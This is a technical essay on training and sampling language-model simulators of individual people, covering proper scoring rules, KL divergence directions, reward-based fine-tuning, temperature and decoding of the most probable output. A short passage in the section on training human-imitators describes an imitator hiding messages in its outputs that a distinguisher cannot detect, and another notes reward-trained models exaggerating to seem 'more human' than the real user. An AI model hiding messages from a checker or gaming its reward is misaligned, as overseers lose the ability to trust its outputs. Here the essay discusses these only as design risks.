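Proper scores also reward correct probabilities for rare outputs, but only slightly. In the table, the simulator that lowers the probability of C from 0.02 to 0.002 has a log loss only 0.028 nats higher than the perfect simulator's, and a Brier loss 0.0005 higher. If it gave C zero probability, its Brier loss would still be only 0.0006 higher than the perfect simulator's. Its log loss would become infinite, but only after the researcher chose C.

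Someone who wants C has to wait 500 draws on average for the first one instead of 50. Their chance of seeing C at least once in 100 draws falls from 87% to 18%.

The worse simulator may even score better on a short test. When the researcher picks A or B, its log loss is 0.018 nats lower than the perfect simulator's, because it has moved probability from C to those two. When she picks C, its log loss is 2.3 nats higher. In a test of 50 problems with these odds, there is a 36% chance that she never picks C, in which case the worse simulator scores better. The expected gap between the two simulators reaches twice its standard error after about 530 problems for log loss and about 1,100 for Brier loss, and few researchers leave a record of that many comparable problems.

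A fair test of rare outputs has to include occasions when they could have occurred but did not. If the test includes only the problems on which the person picked C, a simulator that always predicts C gets the best possible score.

For numerical outputs, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that no expected score can single out certain properties of a distribution's tail, such as the index that describes how fast the probabilities of extreme values fall. C is not as bad, because a strictly proper score will eventually separate 0.02 from 0.002, but doing so takes a lot of data.

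These scores measure prediction, and C hardly matters for predicting what the researcher will do next. If C matters because it might be her best idea, a builder cannot rely on a good average score to show that the simulator gives C the right probability.

### Calibration

A simulator is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when it gives an option a probability of 0.40, the person should choose that option 40% of the time. Like a proper score, a calibration check needs only one answer per question, because it pools different questions that received the same stated probability. Brier did this with 85 rain forecasts. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.80 or more, it rained only half the time. Their forecasts were informative, since rain was more common after higher forecasts, but their probabilities were too high.

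A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being informative. One who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day will be calibrated, as long as the climate does not change, without knowing anything about tomorrow. Gneiting and Raftery therefore distinguish calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. They think a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

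A simulator can go wrong in the same way. If it cannot distinguish a researcher who favours A from one with the odds of A and C reversed, it gives both of them probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 for A, B and C, as in the earlier example. In a field with equal numbers of each kind, these are also the overall frequencies, so the simulator is perfectly calibrated across the field even though its forecast contains nothing specific to any researcher. Proper scores do penalise this. The simulator's expected log loss is 1.09 nats, against 0.76 for one that gives each researcher's own odds, and its Brier loss is 0.66 against 0.50.

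Testing on one person's record does not fully solve the problem. Our researcher might nearly always pick A on some kinds of problem and nearly always pick B on others. A simulator that gives her overall frequencies for every problem would be calibrated for and specific to her, but it would miss this pattern. Calibration checks are also a weak test of rare outputs because they usually group similar probabilities together. With ten equal bands from 0 to 1, the probabilities 0.02 and 0.002 fall into the same band.

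A better test is to compare the simulator's proper score with that of a forecast based only on the group's frequencies, using the same questions. If the simulator does no better, there is no evidence that it has learned anything about the individual. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey respondents, reports log and Brier losses alongside such simple baselines and finds that language models mimic the group average far better than they mimic any individual in the group.

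## Training a model to cover a person's outputs or to pick one

Likelihood training has the right goal, since expected log loss is lowest when the simulator's probabilities equal the person's. But no trained model matches a person exactly, and the training objective affects which errors remain. Some objectives leave a simulator that produces outputs the person never would, while others leave one that omits things she might well say.

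### The two directions of divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the part of the expected log loss that comes from the simulator's errors, has two directions. If p(i) is the person's probability for output i and q(i) is the simulator's, they are:

- Forward KL divergence = Σ p(i) ln (p(i)/q(i))
- Reverse KL divergence = Σ q(i) ln (q(i)/p(i))

The forward divergence weights each output by how often the person produces it, and it becomes infinite if the simulator gives zero probability to something she might say. The reverse divergence weights each output by how often the simulator produces it, so it becomes infinite if the simulator might say something she would never say.

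Likelihood training minimises the forward divergence, since the rest of the average log loss depends only on the person.

The two directions can rank the same pair of simulators differently. For the researcher with odds of 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02, the table compares a simulator that always proposes A with one that picks among A, B and C at random.

| Simulator's odds for A, B and C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
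|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.54 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The forward divergence is lower for the simulator that picks at random, even though it proposes C far too often, while the reverse divergence is lower for the one that always proposes A. Both divergences are zero for a simulator with her exact odds, so the direction matters only when something prevents an exact match, such as a limited model or too little data.

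### Two clusters and one curve

Suppose someone asks the researcher how long a new project will take. With probability 0.6, she plans to reuse old code and gives an answer close to 10 weeks. Otherwise, she plans to start from scratch and gives an answer close to 30 weeks. In each case, her answers have a standard deviation of 2 weeks. The simulator can represent only a single bell curve, which has one peak.

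Minimising the forward divergence gives the curve the same mean (18 weeks) and standard deviation (10 weeks) as her answers overall. The curve then peaks at 18 weeks, an answer she would almost never give. About 44% of the simulator's draws fall between 14 and 26 weeks, compared with about 2% of her answers, and 4% of the draws are negative. Minimising the reverse divergence gives a curve centred on 10 weeks with a standard deviation of 2 weeks. Every draw is then believable, but the simulator never gives the longer estimates that make up 40% of her answers.

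| Simulator's curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 18, standard deviation 10 | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| Mean 10, standard deviation 2 | 19.3 | 0.51 |

For this reason, people call the forward direction mode-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking. The second name is a little misleading, because minimising the reverse divergence is not the same as finding a single best guess. Blessing, Celik and colleagues (2023) point out in *Information Maximizing Curriculum* that it is equivalent to maximising the average of ln p(i) over the simulator's outputs plus the entropy of the simulator's distribution. The average is highest when the simulator always gives the mode, while the entropy is higher when its outputs are more spread out. A flexible enough model trained on the sum ends up with the person's whole distribution, rather than the mode alone, as it would without the entropy term.

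### The case for picking one

In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue for the reverse direction in robotics. Their example is a driver who sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right. A robot trained to maximize likelihood, with its steering modeled as a single bell curve, averages the two and hits the obstacle. They argue that imitating one of the expert's solutions is enough for many tasks, and that a robot that always turns left fails in a predictable and safe way.

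Their framework covers divergences of the form Σ q(i) f(p(i)/q(i)), where f is convex. Setting f(u) = u ln u gives the forward KL divergence, and f(u) = −ln u gives the reverse. They show that behaviour cloning, which is likelihood training on an expert's actions, minimises the forward divergence. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains the robot against a program trained to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the expert's, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the two distributions symmetrically, and in their examples it behaved sometimes like the forward KL divergence and sometimes like the reverse.

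In their simplest experiment, an expert chooses actions a and b equally often and never chooses c. The learner can always choose a, always choose b, or use a mixture that gives a and b equal probability and gives the rest to c. Minimizing the forward divergence selects the mixture. The formula implies that this would hold even if the mixture chose c 98% of the time, because always choosing a has an infinite forward divergence. Minimizing the reverse divergence generally selects a or b. In a small grid with an undesirable square in the middle, minimizing the reverse divergence also selected one of the expert's routes around the square, while the other two objectives selected a policy that headed between the routes.

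These examples support the mathematics, but they are small enough that Ke and colleagues could check every possible policy. Their larger tests, on simulated robots, used experts with only one way of doing each task, so the tests could not show whether the method picks one way when there are several. The researchers also had to mix in some of the task's true reward to make training reliable in those tests.

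The reverse divergence is also harder to use, because calculating it requires the person's probabilities for whatever the simulator produces, and nobody knows these. The forward divergence requires only the person's recorded outputs and the simulator's probabilities for them. Ke and colleagues estimate the unknown probabilities by training a program to compare the person's outputs with the simulator's, or by asking the person about the situations the simulator gets into. They acknowledge that the estimate could need an exponentially large number of samples.

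Their argument also depends on the purpose. A robot that always turns left gets past the tree, but a simulator of the researcher that always gives about 10 weeks misleads anyone who wants to know how she might plan the project. If the two clusters are equally likely, which one the simulator picks can depend on where training started, so its answer may be arbitrary even as a summary of her habits.

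### A more expressive model

The simulator in the example has to choose only because one bell curve cannot have two peaks. A language model can give "reuse" a probability of 0.6 and "rewrite" 0.4, pick one, and then compute every later token given that choice. Likelihood training therefore does not have to produce a blend of the two plans.

Robotics has largely moved the same way. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a growing use of generative models that turn random noise into an action, so different noise can lead to different actions. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) calls such models a dominant approach to robotic manipulation because they can represent several distinct ways of acting. Blessing and colleagues instead train several small models, each specialising in the demonstrations it can reproduce, and reward the set for covering all the demonstrations.

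It is less clear whether the new models are better because they represent several ways of acting. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) questions how much they learn distinct alternatives, even on benchmarks that supposedly require them. The *World Model* survey cites a 2026 finding by Pan and colleagues that generative models beat direct prediction because added noise and repeated correction keep their actions closer to plausible ones. *MARS Policy* (2026) proposes a robot that keeps several options only where they matter.

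More varied demonstrations can make a model perform worse. In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated sets of demonstrations that differed in how much a robot arm's path to its target varied. As variety increased, success rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to the robot having several strategies and too little information to choose between them. For a large pretrained model, more variety mostly lowered success.

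These studies measure whether a robot completes its task, so they give little evidence of how well it reproduces how likely the demonstrator was to choose each option. They do suggest that a model that can represent several options may still not have learned them properly. A person simulator has to reproduce these probabilities, and learning them may take more data than learning one reliable way to act.

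Expressive models trained in the forward direction can still produce bad outputs, because the loss penalizes them only lightly. Suppose that at each token a language model gives 1% of its probability to tokens that would make no sense from this person, but otherwise matches the person's distribution exactly. This adds only 0.01 nats per token to the log loss, but a sampled reply of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one such token.

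### Two proposals for training human-imitators

People working on AI alignment considered similar choices for text. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, discusses how to train a system on questions and human answers so that it answers new questions as a human would.

One proposal is to train the imitator against a distinguisher, a second system that is trained to tell the imitator's answers from a human's, and to reward the imitator when the distinguisher gets this wrong. The distinguisher can expose obvious failures. For example, if humans always solve Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the distinguisher can check the solutions. An efficient imitation of the human, if one exists, also earns a good score. But the imitator may differ from the human in important ways that the distinguisher cannot detect. In Arbital's example, an imitator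 produces photos of cat drawings, as the humans do, but hides messages in them.

The other proposal, which Arbital calls retrodiction, scores the imitator by the log-probability it gives the human's actual answer. Hidden messages are no longer a problem, since the imitator gains nothing from answers that no human gave. But it is hard to tell from the score whether the imitation is bad in absolute terms. Also, a behaviour that is easy to imitate may not be easy to model in a way that provably gives it high probability.

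An ordinary language model mostly avoids that last difficulty because it computes the probability of any text directly. The difficulty returns when a model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the answer is then an average over every line of reasoning the model might have followed, and there are far too many to check. Gandhi and colleagues use a log-probability reward to train a model's reasoning before each reply. In practice, this training maximises a lower bound on the quantity that likelihood training would maximise.

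Under the distinguisher proposal, the imitator can also learn the right frequencies, as long as the distinguisher keeps learning too. Suppose an imitator of the researcher always proposes A. B and C must then come from the researcher, and an A is more likely to come from the imitator. A distinguisher that has learned this is right 71% of the time, even if it is given only one answer at a time. The imitator can reduce this to 50% only by proposing A, B and C as often as the researcher does. A distinguisher that had not been trained on the imitator's recent answers would have no basis for attributing an ordinary-looking A to the imitator.

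### Matching the real reply

In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) train a simulator to match a user's real reply. They argue that imitating the exact words teaches a model to copy surface habits, such as emojis, while getting the user's opinion wrong. Their simulator instead learns to describe the user's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating, and then to write a reply. A second language model scores how well the descriptions and the reply agree with the user's real reply.

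They tested it on six datasets with 216,000 responses from 26,000 users, including news comments, book reviews and emails. Its average agreement with the real reply was 13.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 10.4 for the best alternative and 9.5 for the model before any training. Ordinary likelihood training lowered the score to 6.5.

That last figure could mean that likelihood training works badly. Wu and colleagues found that the resulting replies were often too long and often took the opposite side from the user, which would be a real fault if the user's opinions are stable. But the low figure could also come from the similarity score itself, because a simulator that gave each possible reply with exactly the right probability would score lower than one that always gave a safe, central answer.

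In a separate study, 111 people each wrote a response to a Reddit post and then rated how similar three models' responses were to their own. The new simulator's response was rated most similar 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. The study compared the models only with each other. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a user might not write the same response twice, and they leave the diversity of simulated responses to future work.

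### Rewarding what the user could have said

Wang and colleagues, who object to matching one recorded reply, aim for a reply the user *could* have given. They call their method Turing-RL. They first trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, on real replies, and then continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. They compared three rewards:

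- The Turing reward comes from a larger language model that sees the user's earlier messages, the real reply and the generated reply, and rates from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be the user's.
- The similarity reward, adapted from *HUMANLM*, measures how well the generated reply covers the main points of the real one.
- The log-probability reward is the model's average log-probability per token for the real reply, after it has written some reasoning.

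Their objection to matching a single reply applies to similarity but not, in general, to log-probability, because likelihood training combines evidence from comparable problems. Each time the researcher's record shows B, training raises the model's probability of B and lowers that of the other options. For a softmax model, the average push on option i's score is proportional to p(i) − q(i), where p(i) is her probability of choosing i and q(i) is the model's, so the push is zero for every option only when the two sets of probabilities match. A similarity score averaged over the same problems would still be highest for a model that always answers A.

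The log-probability reward in their experiments differs slightly from ordinary likelihood training, though, because it is divided by the length of the reply, which gives long replies less weight. If a user is equally likely to send a 10-token reply or a 20-token one, a model that can assign any probabilities would maximise this reward by making the shorter reply twice as probable as the longer one. A poor result with this reward would therefore not show that likelihood is the wrong target.

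The researchers tested the simulators on people's conversations with chatbots, drawn from a dataset of 1,500 participants in 75 countries, and on Reddit discussions. None of the test users had appeared in the training data. The researchers also recruited 360 people to read a user's history and choose which of two replies the user had written. The table shows how often these readers chose the model's reply instead. The researchers left the log-probability version out of the human test because it had done worse with an automated judge.

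| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Then the similarity reward | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Then the Turing reward | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Each figure has a 95% margin of about 0.05 or 0.06. On chat, the Turing reward did significantly better than both alternatives. On Reddit, it beat likelihood training alone but not the similarity reward. Wang and colleagues advise treating the human results as a check on broad trends, especially on Reddit, where participants took longer to judge each pair.

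As in the Dennett test, a perfect imitation would score at chance, which is 0.5 here, so a higher win rate does not always mean better imitation. The score of 0.57 on chat, with a range of about 0.52 to 0.62, suggests that people could detect a difference but mistook which reply was human. Likelihood training alone scored 0.49, which is closer to 0.5.

A simulator could exceed 0.5 by being more typical than the person. If a judge always chose the approach the researcher is more likely to take, and guessed when both were the same, a simulator that always proposed A would win 71% of the time. An example from the chat data offers weak evidence of this effect. The real user changed the direction of the conversation, while every model's reply stayed with the previous message. The model may also have won by imitating the user's writing style well.

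In early experiments, the researchers saw the model become "more human" than people, so they capped the reward at a rating of 5. A rating of 4, meaning the judge cannot tell the model from the user, gets a reward of 0.50, and a rating of 5 or more gets 0.67. The cap limits the incentive to exaggerate, but the model still gets a higher reward for seeming slightly more like the user than the user did.

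Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the simulator gives varied replies to the same message. Their test used one generated reply for each real one, so a simulator with a single fixed reply per message could have had the same win rate. They do cite evidence that language models with different assigned personas still converge on narrow patterns of behaviour.

### Why reinforcement learning narrows outputs

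The average reward of a simulator is Σ q(i) r(i), where r(i) is the average reward for output i. As with the linear score for forecasts, this is highest when the simulator puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. Suppose the judge rates A, B and C at 5, 4 and 3, which earn 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33 with the capped reward. A simulator with the researcher's exact odds averages 0.59, while one that always proposes A gets 0.67. If A and B earned the same reward, splitting the probability between them 58 to 40 would earn no more than any other split.

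Even a slight difference in reward can be enough to train a model to favor one reply over another. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples four replies to each message, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two replies propose A, two propose B, and A scores slightly higher, each A gets +1 and each B gets −1, however small the gap is. Training then makes A more probable and B less probable, so later groups contain fewer Bs.

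Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. The objective becomes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the reverse direction, with the starting model in place of the person. If p₀(i) is the starting model's probability for output i, the best possible simulator has

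q(i) = p₀(i) e^(r(i)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output keeps some of its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If the starting model has the researcher's exact odds and the rewards are 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33, the results are:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

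Wang and colleagues set β to 0.001. In this example, that would multiply the odds of A against B by about 10⁷², so the penalty is much too weak to keep B from effectively disappearing at the optimum. The formula is only a rough guide to what happened to their model, because training may stop well before the optimum, and their method rescales the rewards and averages the penalty over tokens. Their cap also means that training doesn't favor one reply over another when the judge rates both 5 or higher.

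A stronger penalty would keep more of the starting model's spread, including its mistakes. A builder could instead reward the right frequencies directly. Since training already samples four replies to each message, each reply's reward could be its average distance from the other three minus its distance from the real reply. If the distance is 0 for the same approach and 1 for different ones, the expected reward for proposing A is p(A) − q(A), which is positive when the simulator proposes A too rarely and negative when it proposes A too often. This turns the sampling-based proper score from earlier into a reward.

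The effect on C depends on what the reward measures. Training with a judge that scores how much a reply resembles the researcher will tend to remove C. If the reward is instead 1 for an approach that works and 0 for one that doesn't, and β is 0.2, the probability of C rises from 0.02 to 0.75. The simulator then usually produces her best idea, but its probability of doing so no longer matches how likely she was to have that idea.

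## Sampling temperature and why the most probable text is a poor best guess

A trained simulator still needs a rule for choosing outputs from its probabilities. The usual control is the temperature, T. If the model gives option i a probability q(i), sampling at temperature T changes that probability to

q_T(i) = q(i)^(1/T) / Σ q(j)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the options and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the researcher's odds of 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02 become 0.3364, 0.16 and 0.0004. Dividing each by their total, 0.4968, gives about 0.68, 0.32 and 0.0008. The average wait for approach C rises from 50 draws to about 1,240.

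| Temperature | A | B | C | Average wait for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.092 | 11 draws |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 50 draws |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.005 | about 200 draws |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.0008 | about 1,240 draws |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.000001 | about 870,000 draws |

As T approaches 0, the simulator always proposes A. As T grows, the three approaches become equally likely.

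A high temperature makes C more likely, but it also raises the probability of everything else the researcher would seldom write. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. If 10,000 senseless tokens share 1% of the probability equally, and the researcher's three options share the rest in their usual proportions, then raising T to 2 increases the senseless tokens' total share to 87%.

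Many programs also truncate the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p. Zenn and Geiping note in *When are likely answers right?* (2026) that a low temperature makes improbable tokens rarer, whereas truncation removes them. If a single token determined the researcher's approach, a threshold of 0.95 would keep only A and B, whose probabilities add up to 0.98, so C would never appear.

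A good reason to lower the sampling temperature is that it reduces errors the model learned from its data. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) describes a hypothetical collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A model that learned this collection perfectly would make ten errors per story on average. If each word has only one possible misspelling, sampling at T = 0.5 reduces this to about 1.2. But lowering the temperature also makes rare ideas less likely, and if the typos are the person's own, a faithful simulator should make them too.

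Only sampling at T = 1 without truncation draws from the distribution the model learned, which may differ from the person's. If the learned distribution is too flat, a temperature slightly below 1 can bring it closer to the person's, which a builder can check by comparing log loss at several temperatures on choices the model did not see in training. A low temperature can also help when the aim is to play better chess than the players in the training data. Changing the temperature does little for a model that has collapsed and gives nearly the same answer at every setting.

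### Sharpening words and sharpening texts

Programs apply temperature to one token at a time. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call it a common misconception that this has the same effect as sharpening the probabilities of whole texts.

For example, suppose the first word of the researcher's proposal determines whether she proposes A, B or C. She has ten equally likely ways to word A, each with a probability of 0.058, but only one way to word B and one to word C. At T = 0.5, word-by-word sampling picks A 68% of the time, as before. Sharpening whole texts instead squares the probability of each complete proposal, so the ten versions of A contribute 10 × 0.058², or 0.034, while the one version of B contributes 0.40², or 0.16. After rescaling, A has only a 17% probability and B has 82%.

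The two methods differ in how they rescale:

- Word by word: q(text)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …), where Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the sums that rescale the probabilities at each token
- Whole text: q(text)^(1/T) / Z, where Z is the same for every text

In the example, the sum at the second step is 0.1 after A, because each of the ten options has a squared probability of 0.01, and 1 after B. Dividing by these sums makes each version of A ten times more probable relative to B than it would be under whole-text sharpening. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the methods agree only if the product of these sums is the same for every text. At T = 1, all the sums equal 1, so the methods agree.

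Word order also matters, because if the ten versions of A began with ten different words, word-by-word sampling at T = 0.5 would favour B too. The 0.0008 figure for C therefore holds only when one token determines the approach. With real proposals, a builder who lowers the temperature usually cannot tell how much this changes the odds of each idea.

### Why the most probable text is untypical

Sharpening the distribution over whole texts as far as possible leaves only its mode, the single most probable text. The mode is a natural best guess when choosing from a short list of options, but the most probable long text can be quite unlike anything the person would write.

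Coin tosses show why the most probable text is a poor best guess. If a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence with 60 heads. But about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have 60 heads, and only one has 100. About 97% of the time, 100 tosses give between 50 and 70 heads, while the chance of all heads is about 6.5 × 10⁻²³.

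A reply also contains many small choices, such as which word to use, whether to give an example and when to stop. If the person takes the likelier option 60% of the time, the most probable reply is one in which she takes it every time, which is not typical of her. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that text seems human when it carries close to the average amount of information for natural language. Information here is the negative logarithm of the text's probability, so the most probable text carries the least.

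### The empty translations

The clearest early evidence came from machine translation. Translation programs had usually used beam search to look for the most probable translation. Beam search extends several partial translations at once and keeps the most probable ones. It can miss the most probable full translation, so nobody knew exactly which translations the models gave the highest probability.

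*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes an exact search for a translation model's most probable output. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so the search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of the 2,169 English sentences tested, the model's most probable German translation was empty. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, it was nearly always empty.

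Beam search that kept ten partial translations at each step missed the most probable translation 57.7% of the time, but its output was better as a result. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, while exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1. Ruling out very short translations did not solve the problem, because many of the most probable remaining ones were still too short. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the problem was in the model.

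Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute much of the problem to searching for the mode instead. They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from models for German, Sinhala and Nepali, each paired with English. Depending on the language and test set, at most a third of the sentences had an empty translation among their samples, and those sentences had only about 1.2 empty translations per 1,000 samples on average. The samples also matched human translations more closely than beam search output did in length and, in most cases, in word use.

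The empty translation was the most probable because the other translations split the probability among so many wordings. For between 41.5% and 87.3% of sentences from outside the training data, all 1,000 sampled translations were different, so none could be chosen as the most frequent.

Both explanations are partly true. Human translators hardly ever hand in a blank page, so a model that does so once in 1,000 times is making a mistake, but this adds only about 0.001 nats to the log loss. Searching for the single most probable output, however, makes the model return a blank page for half the test set.

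A single draw was not a good translation either. On the sentences from outside the training data, the average draw scored 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations, compared with 28.6 for beam search. Draws show what the model has learned, but someone who needs one answer still has to choose among them.

### The same problem in language models

Yoshida and colleagues applied exact search to LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained to follow instructions. Across 1,000 instructions, the most probable response was empty 70.7% of the time for LLaMA-7B, 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. When LLaMA-7B's most probable response was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with one right answer. The empty responses from Alpaca and Guanaco were mostly to open-ended questions, which are closer to asking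 a researcher for an idea.

These are small, old models, and the percentages could be very different for current ones. But Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model can have a bad mode. They imagine a paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and training data in which one of ten bad texts occasionally replaces the abstract. If this happens more often than about 8 times in 10³⁰, each bad text is more probable than any single good abstract, even if someone sampling from the model would almost never see a bad one.

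Suppose a researcher could word her proposal in 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ways, but sends a blank message by accident one time in a billion. The most probable output of a perfect simulator of her would be the blank message, because each wording of the proposal is far less likely than that.

Yoshida and colleagues suggest searching for the most probable text that has a chosen property, such as a given length. For a translation model and a story-writing model, the most probable outputs of a fixed length were nearly always fluent if that length left room for a complete sentence. They could only search outputs of up to 12 tokens, though, and fixing the length would not rule out other bad modes, such as a copy of the question.

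More recently, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found the same bias towards short texts in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They trained each model to match its own whole-text distribution at T = 0.25, and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into answers that were far too short. Approximate sampling methods avoided this only because they never got close to the target distribution.

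The version trained to follow instructions still produced outputs of reasonable length and solved 78.4% of competition mathematics problems, compared with 75.4% for ordinary word-by-word sampling at the same temperature. Mild sharpening also raised the chance that at least one of many draws was correct, while stronger sharpening lowered it. So mild sharpening can help when most improbable outputs are slips. But these problems have known answers, and the result doesn't show what would happen to an idea like C.

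Picking the most probable of several draws is also an unreliable way to find a correct answer. Zenn and Geiping compared eight sampling and search methods on six benchmarks. Across questions, the answers a model gave higher probability were often more likely to be correct, but among different answers to the same question, probability was a poor guide to which was right. Their tests measure correctness rather than resemblance to a person, but they remove one possible reason to choose the most probable text, that it might at least be the model's best answer.

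### Guessing the idea instead of the wording

A user who asks what the researcher would propose wants to know her approach, and seldom cares about the exact words. So the best guess should be the most probable idea, counting all its wordings together. Nobody can list every wording, but a builder can estimate the total from draws:

1. Draw many proposals, say 100, at T = 1 without truncation.
2. Group the proposals that express the same idea.
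3. Take each group's share of the draws as the probability of its idea.
4. Choose the largest group and show one proposal from it.

With the researcher's odds, 100 draws would put A ahead of B about 96% of the time.

The second step can use a method from research on detecting unreliable answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a program that compares each new text with the existing groups. The text joins a group if it and a member of that group imply each other, and otherwise it starts a new one. This works well for short factual answers. But two research proposals can share an idea and differ in so many details that neither implies the other, so for proposals the program should compare one-sentence summaries of the ideas.

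The third step also needs care. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes two ways to weight the groups: counting draws, or adding up the model's probabilities for the texts drawn. When the texts are long and none repeats, the second way counts probability twice, because a more probable text is more likely to be drawn and also gets more weight when it is. The expected weight of a group is then proportional to the sum of the squared probabilities of its texts, as if whole texts had been sharpened at T = 0.5. In the example with ten wordings of A, this would make B the best guess, so counting draws is safer.

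### How finely to group ideas

The best guess depends on what counts as the same idea. If A is an experiment that the researcher could run on either of two datasets, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28, and B is a proof with a probability of 0.40, there are two reasonable answers:

| Grouping | Probabilities | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| By type of approach | experiment 0.58, proof 0.40, C 0.02 | the experiment |
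| By approach and dataset | first dataset 0.30, second dataset 0.28, proof 0.40, C 0.02 | the proof |

Both answers are correct because they answer different questions. With the finest grouping, every draw is its own group and the choice among them is arbitrary. With the coarsest, the best guess is that she would propose some way of working on the problem, which is certain but useless. Programs that group texts automatically also need a rule for how broad the groups should be. In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), a low threshold requires strict agreement in meaning and a high one allows broader groups.

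The right level of grouping depends on what the user will do with the answer. Someone deciding whether to hire a programmer or a mathematician needs to know whether the imitated person would run an experiment or write a proof, while someone ordering a dataset needs the finer grouping. The builder should fix the level before looking at the draws, because otherwise they can easily pick the grouping that gives the answer they expected.

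### Choosing the draw most similar to the rest

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding avoids fixed groups. It chooses the output with the highest average similarity to everything the model might produce, and Eikema and Aziz use a simple approximation:

1. Draw S outputs, y₁ to y_S, from the model.
2. Use each draw in turn as a candidate h, and compute its average similarity to the draws, (1/S) Σ u(y_s, h), where u is a measure of similarity.
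3. Choose the candidate with the highest average.

An empty output is unlike the other draws, so this method ranks it low even if it is the most probable text. With 30 draws per sentence, the method scored 28.8 on METEOR for sentences from outside the training data, about the same as beam search. It did better than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala and worse for German, for which the model had much more training data.

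The other kinds of best guess are special cases of this method. If u is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, the ideal choice is the mode. If u is 1 for texts that express the same idea and 0 otherwise, a candidate's score is the share of draws that express its idea, so the method picks a candidate from the largest group.

With partial similarity, the choice still depends on how closely related the ideas are. In the example of the experiment with two possible datasets, let s be the similarity between its two versions, and let every other pair of different ideas have zero similarity. The first version scores 0.30 + 0.28s and the proof scores 0.40, so the experiment wins only if s is above about 0.36. Instead of deciding which ideas to group together, the builder now decides how similar they are, and a builder who uses a ready-made similarity measure makes that decision without noticing.

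Choosing by similarity can also favour a compromise, like the earlier vague reply that touched on three approaches. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives an example in which a customer complains about a faulty router. The instructions allow either a list of repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not a mix of the two. Ordinary MBR decoding chose a reply that mixed them.

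Another test used 3,000 cases with several distinct kinds of reply, such as questions, statements and offers. The reply chosen by similarity was the best representative of its kind in only 36% of cases with one common measure, and 48% with another. Taking the kinds of reply into account raised these figures considerably. When simulating a researcher, this means grouping the proposals by idea first and using similarity only to pick a representative from the largest group.

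Ordinary MBR decoding can only return one of the draws. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) instead converts each draw into a simpler form, in which a program can calculate the best answer directly. If the question is how many weeks a project will take, the program can extract the number from each draw and report the median, even if no draw contains it.

A guess that takes the person's usual option at every point in a paper will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, as with the 500 routine questions earlier. A builder who needs a full paper should therefore choose the most probable idea and then show an ordinary random sample from the possible papers that share it. The idea is then a best guess, while the details vary as the person's own would.

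## Whether current simulators reproduce the spread of human answers

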